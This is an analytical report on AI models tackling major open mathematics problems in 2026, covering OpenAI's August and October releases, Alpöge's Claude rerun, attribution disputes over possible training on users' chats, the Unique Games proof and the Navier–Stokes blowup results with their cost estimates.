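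Fame is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model, but that doesn't mean most famous problems are easy. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test a month or two later, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures. The two July successes used different prompts and perhaps much larger budgets, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the test suggests that a good part of the apparent success of short prompts comes from choosing the right problem, or from trying many and announcing the ones that worked.

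## OpenAI's batches of results in August and October 2026

When OpenAI published ten results on 1 August 2026, it did not say how many problems it had tried, so readers could not tell whether these were a few successes among many attempts. On 6 October it published results on 372 problems and said that its model had attempted about 4,000.

### The ten August results

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the August results to an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. According to OpenAI, nobody had made progress on the main question in any of the ten problems for at least a decade.

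Ehrhart's volume conjecture, one of the easiest to state, concerns the maximum volume of a convex shape (one without dents) whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the maximum area is 4.5, which the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) attains. Astra determined the maximum volume in every dimension.

OpenAI describes what the ten problems have in common, but not how its staff chose the problems they gave to Astra. It also didn't release the prompts, although it had for the cycle double cover conjecture. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a prompt suggested a strategy or told the model which answer to look for. For example, Astra disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, but outsiders can't tell whether the prompt asked for a disproof.

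The announcement also left out the failures. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. He added that it hadn't spent much on each problem and could use far more test-time compute. The blogger thezvi quoted the post in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

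OpenAI says that its system generated the mathematical arguments and that humans prepared the manuscripts with help from Astra, which then formalized each argument in Lean. The company takes responsibility for the proofs. Because the Lean versions came last, a person or an AI system had already chosen which arguments to write up, but OpenAI doesn't explain how.

With each proof, OpenAI released the model's narration of its thinking. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes this narration as a reconstruction based on reasoning traces that OpenAI has not published. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, who had worked for years on one of the ten problems, found the narration "interesting but opaque". The one for his problem states the problem and then goes straight to the key idea. Such a narration is much less useful than a log for finding out what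 people contributed.

### What the $2,000 covers

OpenAI gives roughly $2,000 as the price of the "total number of tokens" that the solutions required, so the figure covers all ten problems and averages about $200 each. Science Media Centre's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* also describes it as a total. Willison instead reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each problem.

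OpenAI calculated this cost using its developer prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. OpenAI's wording covers only the search for solutions, so the figure seems to exclude the later manuscripts and Lean proofs, as well as the problems Astra failed to solve. It is unclear whether the figure includes failed runs on the ten problems.

The failures could easily cost more than the successes. If Astra solved one in ten of the problems it tried, at about $200 each, OpenAI would have paid about $2,000 per solution, which is also Willison's figure. If it solved one in a hundred, each solution would have cost about $20,000. Someone planning to try a particular open problem needs these higher figures, because they can't know in advance whether the model can solve it.

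### Alpöge's rerun with Claude Fable

OpenAI's announcement also lacked a comparison with older models. Marcus complained that there was no control group, and thezvi thinks OpenAI should at least have given Sol the same problems and a similar budget. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, ran his own comparison by giving the ten problems to Claude Fable. After 24 hours he had solutions to five.

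Alpöge described the set-up as "totally autonomous", with a generic prompt, no internet access and extra precautions against leaks. He listed the solved problems as numbers 4 to 8. The table relies on the assumption that he numbered them as OpenAI did, which fits his mention of Ehrhart's conjecture, the eighth problem on OpenAI's list.

| | Problem | Astra's result | Fable after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
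| 1 | Sphere packing | Tighter limits on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space | |
| 2 | Binary and spherical codes | Much tighter limits on the size of error-correcting codes | |
| 3 | Non-sofic groups | Such groups exist | |
| 4 | Connes's rigidity conjecture | False | Solved |
| 5 | Arithmetic circuits | New minimum costs for computing a quantity called the permanent | Solved |
| 6 | Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning many games at once shrinks exponentially | Solved |
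| 7 | Closest vector problem | Hard even to solve approximately | Solved |
| 8 | Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The maximum volume in every dimension | Solved |
| 9 | Multicolour Ramsey numbers | They grow faster than exponentially | |
| 10 | Two conjectures about graphs | Settled Erdős problems 146 and 180 | |

The result is good evidence that these five proofs didn't require Astra. Fable was already in use in July, before OpenAI announced its proofs, so it probably didn't learn them in training. Alpöge also wrote that Ehrhart's conjecture was the only problem so far for which both models had found basically the same argument. If OpenAI's proofs had leaked into his runs, more of the arguments would probably match.

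The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought the rerun supported his suspicion that Astra was not a major advance over Sol. He attributed the ten results to a concerted effort to draw out abilities that Sol partly had too. About a month before the announcement, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on quantum parallel repetition and it made little progress, which suggests that either the newer models or the set-up made a difference. Yuen's trial and Alpöge's differed in both the model and the set-up, so they can't show which mattered more.

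The rerun is much weaker evidence of how often Fable would solve a major open problem, because Alpöge began with problems that another model had just solved. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had tried 200 problems to get its ten results. Someone who gave Fable all 200 in July might have got the same five solutions, a success rate of 2.5% instead of 50%. Fable might also have solved some that Astra could not, so the true rate could be higher. But OpenAI's runs had already done most of the work of choosing problems for Alpöge, and he didn't have to pay for attempts on the ones Astra couldn't solve.

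The announcement also revealed which answers were correct, so even a generic prompt could have asked for a disproof instead of asking whether the conjecture was true. Alpöge's post doesn't quote the prompt or report how many runs he used on each problem. Twenty-four hours is only the elapsed time, and many agents could have worked in parallel. The rerun is therefore strong evidence of what Fable could do once somebody had found the right problems, but only a starting point for estimating what mathematicians outside the labs could have achieved with it.

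### The dispute over the non-sofic group

Astra's third result led to an argument about whether people had unknowingly supplied ideas. In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done one after another, such as the rotations of a square. Some infinite groups are hard to study directly, so mathematicians try to imitate them with rearrangements of finitely many points.

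A group is sofic if such an imitation can be made as accurate as anyone likes. For any finite selection of the group's operations, one can find a finite set of points and assign each operation a rearrangement of those points. Combining two rearrangements must give the right result at almost every point, and rearrangements for different operations must disagree at almost every point. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew of a group that was not sofic until Astra constructed one more than 25 years later.

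OpenAI acknowledged that its proof relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge. Mathematicians routinely build on published papers. Yuen had proved in 2016 that the chance of winning many quantum games at once shrinks at a polynomial rate, and he was "gratified" that Astra's proof began where his paper had stopped, but he complained that he couldn't see why anyone would have tried the proof's approach.

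A published idea still needs a citation, and OpenAI had a poor record of providing one. Mathematicians had already criticised missing references in its papers on the unit distance problem and the cycle double cover conjecture. Within a week of the August announcement, Antipov (2026) ran the headline *OpenAI украла чужие доказательства… и назвала это прорывом ИИ*, accusing the company of stealing other people's proofs. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, reports that 25 Fields Medalists signed a declaration in September that raised "severe attribution and plagiarism questions" about rushed announcements.

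Thom was concerned about unpublished ideas because he and his colleagues had discussed their work with ChatGPT before OpenAI's announcement. He then noticed that OpenAI's proof showed detailed command of methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising route to a solution. He wrote to Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke at OpenAI to ask whether his conversations could have been in the training data and whether the model could have had access to them while reasoning.

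According to Thom, the reply addressed only direct access to his chats and didn't answer the question about training data. InternetUA adds that OpenAI had earlier denied that its researchers or agents saw other mathematicians' work before publication. But the company said it couldn't completely rule out that de-identified data from the use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom objects that a conversation still contains the mathematical idea after the name is removed.

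OpenAI's two statements are compatible, because a company can keep its researchers and agents away from a user's chats and still train a later model on those chats. If that happened here, Thom and Kun supplied ideas to the proof, although no one could tell from the prompt or the log of the run. Feng and colleagues had the same difficulty telling whether Aletheia had drawn on published papers, but for the unpublished ideas, Thom can't point to a paper that OpenAI should have cited.

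Some evidence suggests that the chats were not necessary. In a post that thezvi quotes, Ryan Fedasiuk reported that both Sol and Claude Fable had since proved in ordinary chats that non-sofic groups exist. Anthropic trained Fable, so it is unlikely to have learned from conversations on OpenAI's servers. However, those proofs came after OpenAI's announcement, so a user could have known the answer and the method. Non-sofic groups were also not among the five problems in Alpöge's more careful test. Even if a model could have found a proof without the chats, Astra may still have used them.

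Only OpenAI can do much to settle the question, by searching its training data for the conversations. Thom's suspicion would be much weaker if they aren't there. If they are, Thom would have a strong case for credit, although their presence wouldn't prove that Astra needed them.

### October: 372 results from about 4,000 problems

The results in OpenAI's October release came from an internal model that the public couldn't use. OpenAI gave a count of attempts for this release, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 research problems during testing. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release over the following days in *On mass-produced math*. The right-hand column below and the counts of full solutions and Lean certificates are calculated from their figures.

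| | Number | Share of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems that OpenAI lists as fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |
| Results with a published prompt | 10 | 0.25% |

In another 27% of the 372, the model solved only special cases, so 6% is a better measure than 9% of how often it settled the question. That is about ten times the share of apparently new results that Aletheia got from 700 Erdős problems in December 2025. The two lists of problems differ, and Leech and colleagues describe the October problems as major ones, so this comparison probably understates the improvement.

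The count could still fall. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Aletheia's count of solved Erdős problems shrank as people found solutions in earlier papers, though a forgotten solution seems less likely for a famous problem. Some of the October results also depend on one another. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions uses two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote.

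By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original questions. McBurnett (2026, *After the heroes*) downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed, without understanding any of them, that they were internally consistent, but that test can't detect a Lean statement that differs from the original question.

### Prompts, compute and people in October

OpenAI said that most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) puts the share at "almost all" and quotes Scientific American's comparison with the Navier–Stokes proof, for which OpenAI used 10,000 agents. If the prompts were generic, people did not steer the agents on these results and supplied almost no ideas. Readers can check directly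 whether the prompts were generic for fewer than 3% of the results, because only ten prompts were published.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole project would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The model may have stopped early on some problems and used its whole budget on others, so the total could be outside that range.

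The average also obscures the most striking result, the model's proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and nobody had previously been able to exclude a strip of any fixed width. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of compute, though it may also have involved more human direction.

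Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) are counterexamples. One explanation for the models' success, which fitted the unit distance problem, is that mathematicians had neglected to look for counterexamples, but it can account for at most those 78 results.

People must at least still have decided where the 4,000 problems should come from. They also took advice on publication from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study, whose members include Timothy Gowers. They seem to have spent less time on the papers themselves than in August, when humans prepared ten manuscripts with the model. In October there were 722 papers, and OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

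### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of those papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as x − y = 3, in which only the remainder after division by a large fixed number p matters. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find one by picking a value for x, working out y, and continuing through the equations that share a variable.

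A few wrong equations ruin this method, because a single error can spread to every value that follows. Khot conjectured that no efficient method can avoid this problem. Specifically, he conjectured that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives is also NP-hard.

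Proving it means translating a problem already known to be NP-hard into equations of this type. The translation encodes each possible answer as a longer string, with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can expose a false answer. Earlier attempts with two standard codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, had failed. The model invented another code, which Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes as "Hadamard with a noise test".

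Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She called the code "completely new" and "bizarre" and said that nobody could read the paper without help from AI. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out using it in this way, and many citations were irrelevant. She had to ask Astra how reliably the code accepts correct answers and rejects false ones, two basic facts that Astra put together from claims throughout the paper.

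The proof came with a Lean certificate, so there was little doubt that it was correct, provided the formal statement was right. But Aaronson wrote the next day that humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. According to his later posts (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz and her colleagues came to understand this one after she spent essentially all her time on it for several weeks during a sabbatical in Berkeley. She worked with Khot himself, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, and they also used GPT-6 Astra.

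By the end of October she had given two talks on the proof, and on 4 November she lectured on it for three hours to nearly 200 people in Austin and online. She explained where the older codes had failed and how the new one avoids their limitations. She also pointed out techniques that may be useful elsewhere, including a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. She did not have time to cover the soundness analysis, which shows that false answers fail the test. Other experts are writing more readable versions of the proof.

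Experts did a lot of this work, but none of it helped the model find the proof. The work also went beyond checking, since Lean can confirm a theorem without anyone knowing why it is true. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code. If people find one, they will have improved the mathematics after the model's proof, as Will Sawin did for the unit distance problem. That shouldn't lower the model's autonomy grade for the original proof.

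### Asking experts to organise the understanding

For its next release, OpenAI assigned this work to people in advance. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, announced three more discoveries. The first is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it also proves the Kakeya conjecture. The second refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logical puzzles take exponentially long to solve. The third concerns the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

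OpenAI calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", a more modest description than in August, when it presented ten "advances". The description also fits OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games proof, which gave specialists a great deal of material but very little explanation. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study the results, and they recommended a different release strategy for each one.

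The shepherds joined once OpenAI had results to release, so they did not steer the model. Their number could still limit how quickly such results become useful. A model can attempt thousands of problems at once, but several of the few people qualified to read the Unique Games proof needed most of a month to do so.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take bits as input and always output a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the output typically changes when that bit flips. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial has low degree and its output varies substantially, at least one bit must have a sizeable influence.

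Two examples show why both conditions matter. The average of n bits has degree 1, and each bit has little influence, but for large n the average of random bits hardly varies. A majority vote varies as much as possible, and each bit has little influence, but only a polynomial of high degree can express it.

Aaronson and Ambainis cared about the conjecture because it implies a limit on the advantage of quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can repeatedly find an influential bit of that polynomial, read it and substitute its value. Once no influential bit remains, the conjecture implies that the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can give the answer. For yes-or-no questions, the quantum algorithm therefore saves at most a polynomial factor in the number of readings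 on most inputs.

The startup's proof shows that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree. The proof has a Lean certificate, and experts have read and understood it. Researchers at MIT and Stanford have written an exposition of it. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the project, which used the startup's harness on an internal Claude model.

Aaronson writes that he doesn't know what role the harness played compared with the model. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release and assumed that the company had tried it. If OpenAI's model did fail, the harness may explain the difference, but so may a stronger Claude model, more compute, or direction from the startup's staff. First Proof's tests don't help much, because some harnesses increased the number of problems solved and others didn't. Running the same internal model several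 times on a bare statement of the conjecture, without the harness, would give a better answer, but only people with access to that model could do this.

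## Navier–Stokes: two mathematicians and ten thousand agents

In September 2026 two groups announced, within a day of each other, that well-known equations for fluid flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the question for a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and several AI models. They proved breakdown for three sets of equations. OpenAI ran thousands of agents for less than four days and proved breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The projects offer an unusual comparison between close human direction and a very large amount of compute, though the two groups proved different theorems and may not have worked independently.

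### Whether a smooth flow can break down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the velocity at each point and p is the pressure, then

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the push from pressure differences, the friction between neighbouring parcels and any outside force f. The viscosity, ν, sets the strength of the friction. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

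A flow is smooth if its velocity and all the velocity's rates of change, of every order, have no jumps or kinks. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Friction works against blowup because it tends to even out the motion. The question is only about the equations, since real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

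Charles Fefferman's official statement of the prize problem lists four versions, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. In versions A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In versions C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force together lead to a breakdown.

Version C is still difficult even though it allows a force f, because f must stay smooth even at the moment of blowup. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and define f as whatever is left over, but OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that this force normally becomes infinite too. A proof needs a flow whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth.

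### The layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Most researchers in this area used computers to find a likely blowup and then proved that the numerical errors were too small to matter. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needs no computer. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, have been extending it since, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

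Their collaborator Laín-Sanclemente (2026) explains the method in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*. The flow is written as an infinite sum of layers, each smaller and more rapidly oscillating than the one before. For every n, the first n layers and the first n pieces of the force must together solve the equations. Subtracting the equations for n − 1 layers from those for n layers gives separate equations for the nth layer.

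At this stage, each layer's equations are at least as hard as the original ones, so the method uses layers that have almost no effect on themselves. The newest layer is also so small that the older flow does little more than stretch or rotate it. Ordinary differential equations can then describe how each layer moves, deforms and grows. The force absorbs the errors from these approximations.

The Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid of uneven density under gravity, give a concrete example. Alpöge and Buckmaster, in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, start with cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid. If a small wave pushes warm fluid upwards, that fluid is lighter than its surroundings and rises further, so the wave grows. A wave with a very short wavelength can have a steep temperature gradient even when its temperature difference is tiny, and that gradient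 drives a still shorter wave.

The growth rate is proportional to the square root of the gradient, so each stage can be faster than the last. Suppose every stage multiplies the gradient by 100. The growth rate then rises tenfold, and the next stage takes a tenth as long. If the first stage takes one second, infinitely many stages finish in 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or about 1.11 seconds, and the gradient becomes infinite. In the actual proof, the gradient grows much faster.

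The method's weakness was that the total force could be rough, because a sum of infinitely many smooth forces, one for each layer, need not be smooth. The number of derivatives a force has measures its roughness, with a fraction describing how regularly the last derivative varies. A smooth force has infinitely many derivatives. In *Finite-time singularity via multi-layer degenerate pendula for the 2D Boussinesq equation*, Córdoba, Laín-Sanclemente and Martínez-Zoroa (2025) obtained a force with almost 1.15 derivatives.

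| Equations | The Madrid group's force | Alpöge and Buckmaster's force |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through porous material | Smooth in space (2024) | Smooth in space and time |
| Boussinesq | Almost 1.15 derivatives (2025) | Smooth in space and time |
| Euler | Almost 1.5 derivatives (2023) | Smooth |
| Navier–Stokes with weakened friction | Slightly more than 1 derivative (2026) | Result not released in September, because the Lean check was unfinished |

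Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also found the main way to make the force smoother. In their work on porous material, they added small correcting layers that cancel the roughest parts of the force, with more corrections for each successive layer. Alpöge and Buckmaster credit them with this principle and the overall strategy.

### What Buckmaster and Alpöge did with the models

In a statement released late on 7 September, Buckmaster writes that he and Alpöge took the programme from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and used language models to "push their program to completion". He says that neither the pair nor a model had proposed it. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the newer Astra only to write up and audit their arguments.

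For most of the year they made slow progress, working through the literature and improving preliminary results until they had blowup for flow through porous material with a fully smooth force. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu describe this proof as an adaptation of the Madrid techniques. The breakthrough came on 15 August 2026, when the pair obtained blowup for both Boussinesq and Euler. They verified the proof in Lean on 22 August.

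According to the "AI statement" in the Boussinesq paper, Alpöge and Buckmaster gave Claude ideas from their work on porous material and from other papers. They also went back and forth with it over various ansätze (guesses at the form of a solution that leave some quantities to determine). These exchanges led to the first blowup proof, and the two mathematicians call Claude's write-up of it the worst "in the history of mathematics".

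They then spent weeks trying to understand the proof and make it readable. They used Claude and Codex to try other ways of organising the argument, including some of their own, and this produced several different proofs. The published proof is simplified and differs from the August original, so a grade for the published proof may not apply to the original.

The published proof differs from the Madrid construction in at least one way. As a temperature wave grows, it sets the fluid spinning, which would interfere with the next wave. Alpöge and Buckmaster rotate the whole pattern in a controlled way that returns the newest wave's spin to zero but preserves its temperature gain. In the 2025 construction, the spin remained after each stage. It isn't clear from the AI statement whether a person or a model thought of the rotation. The project looks like a C on the Aletheia scale, since the mathematicians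 supplied the strategy and earlier results, and the models produced much of the detailed argument.

In a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), Alpöge describes his side of the work more casually, as mostly him and Claude "yoloing random stuff in the corner". This doesn't contradict the AI statement, but it suggests that some of the steering was less deliberate than it looks in the finished paper.

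The pair relied on Lean for more of the checking than they would have liked. Buckmaster had wanted people to read a normal mathematical argument first, but they published early because rumours about their work were spreading. He apologises in particular for the Euler paper, which he calls "AI slop".

### How OpenAI ran its agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August and decided to try it on every open Millennium problem and a few other important ones.

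The staff divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Separate groups received versions A, B, C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

OpenAI also assigned some easier problems. One was whether the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force at all. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found such a blowup, which OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* presents in full. After that the staff intervened several times:

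- They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
- They encouraged different groups to try different approaches.
- They used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put these into new prompts.

A group of about 10,000 agents given such prompts found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

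Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge in a text message that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster objects that this "turned out not to be true". On two calls on 6 September, he first heard that the model had received only the problem statement, then learned that a whole team had worked on it and had tried easier problems first, and that even the prompt he had seen came from Codex. OpenAI's published account confirms that there was a lot of steering.

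Bubeck's claim is more accurate if it refers only to mathematical ideas. None of the listed interventions requires knowledge of fluids, and OpenAI says the follow-up prompts used the agents' own results. According to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics or could contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. But the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

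The staff's interventions still mattered. After seeing the Euler result, the staff switched the agents from several Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes alone, which gave that problem far more compute. A harness could follow a rule such as "move agents to the problem closest to the last success", but in this run people made the decision. On the available evidence, the proof could earn an A on the Aletheia scale, but that grade would not reflect most of what the staff did.

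### The size of the run

OpenAI counted the tokens and messages for the whole effort and for Navier–Stokes alone. Willison calculated what the whole effort would cost at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and the Navier–Stokes cost estimate below uses the same price.

| | All problems | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | about 300 billion | about 130 billion |
| Messages between agents | 4.9 million | 2.7 million |
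| Cost at GPT-6 Astra's price | $15 million | $6.5 million |

The internal model is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it costs to run. However, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", which fits these figures.

If 10,000 agents produced all 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, each produced 13 million on average, or about 41 a second. Each also sent 270 messages, or about one every 20 minutes. Together they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, about a century for a single agent, compared with roughly 5,000 agent-hours for the Euler proof.

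These are only rough averages. OpenAI moved some of the agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result. If nearly all the work took place in the last 38 hours, each agent would have produced about 95 tokens a second. The 130 billion tokens may also include output from groups that found nothing.

Reading all 2.7 million messages at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, which helps explain why the staff relied on Codex to find the useful insights. Codex therefore did some of the selecting that a mathematician does when reading a model's attempts.

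OpenAI also partly disclosed how many problems it attempted. It tried all six open Millennium problems and solved one. The other 170 billion tokens went to the other five Millennium problems, the Euler question and the unnamed "high-impact" problems. Since the staff moved agents away from those five, the run doesn't show how the model would have done on them with the same effort.

### What the agents constructed

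OpenAI's flow is a vortex that becomes thinner and faster as blowup approaches. If τ is the time remaining before blowup, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. The speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Each time τ falls to a hundredth of its value, the radius falls to a tenth and the speed rises slightly more than tenfold.

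The energy stays finite even though the speed grows without bound, because the fast fluid occupies so little space. The core's volume is proportional to the square of its radius times its height, which gives τ^(3/2 − h). Multiplying this by the square of the speed shows that the core's energy scales as τ^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero.

This vortex alone doesn't solve the problem, because in the ring where the core meets the slower flow outside, the equations balance only with a force that becomes infinite. The proof adds short pulses there. An exponentially small outside force starts each pulse, which then grows by drawing energy from the surrounding flow, where neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. The pulses move momentum within the fluid, which cancels the infinite part of the required force. Viscosity later damps them. Further corrections remove what is left, so the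 outside force is smooth.

The pulses appear on finer and finer scales as blowup approaches, much like the layers of the Madrid programme. Laín-Sanclemente lists both of OpenAI's papers among work that uses layer cascades. But the core of the Navier–Stokes vortex keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks, apart from the slow change in its proportions, an idea that comes from the rival approach. OpenAI's introduction links the pulses to other research on waves in fluids and mentions neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa.

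### The two projects compared

| | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Picked a promising programme and extended it from one set of equations to others | Tried every open Millennium problem after a rumour, then concentrated on Navier–Stokes |
| Supplied ideas | The Madrid strategy, their own proof for porous material, possible forms of the solution | None reported from staff, but the agents could read published papers |
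| Steering | Repeated exchanges about the mathematics | Moved agents, shared results between groups, updated the model |
| Compute | Unknown | About 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes |
| Checking | Lean, then weeks of rewriting | Lean, in 17 hours |
| Result | Blowup with a smooth force for porous material, Boussinesq and Euler | Blowup with a smooth force for Navier–Stokes, and with no force for Euler |

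The results overlap only on the Euler equations, where the pair's proof uses a force and OpenAI's does not. Doing without a force is harder because a force can be chosen to absorb errors. The pair had their proof more than two weeks before OpenAI's run began, and OpenAI recognises their priority for it. On Navier–Stokes, the pair believed they had a proof only for a version with weakened friction.

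That version was fairly close to the full problem. Terence Tao wrote on his blog What's new, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, that experts now widely expected blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, and even without one. In a separate post, he wrote that nothing in principle seemed to stop the pair's method from reaching it. So OpenAI completed a step that already looked feasible to an expert, although its staff may not have known this.

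The costs can't be compared. Buckmaster paid for his tools from his research funds, including "a large bill to OpenAI", but gives no amount. Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, but Buckmaster doesn't include them in his list of models. The pair also used weaker OpenAI models than the one behind the 88-hour run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of compute from that of a better model.

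### Where OpenAI's ideas came from

Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen to work on versions C and D, and he knew of almost nobody else working on them. He doesn't believe that a model would find this route in a few days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had also put all their drafts into Codex. When he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions, he got no answer. He stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

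In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher writes that OpenAI could have used confidential drafts, learned indirectly that a particular strategy was promising, or reached a similar method independently.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the drafts. According to TNW, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. As in the dispute over Andreas Thom's chats, the company at first conceded that it couldn't rule out an influence from de-identified user data in training.

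A day later OpenAI was much firmer, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That period includes the August breakthroughs, but the collaboration had lasted a year, and the denial doesn't cover older prompts or mention Alpöge's. A model would probably have learned less from the older drafts, since the pair's main results at that time extended an already public strategy.

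In a post that eChai Ventures quotes, Buckmaster also pointed out that OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, after he and Alpöge had found their proof. He took this as an admission that the training data came from the same period. The date doesn't show that, because a company can train on data it collected much earlier.

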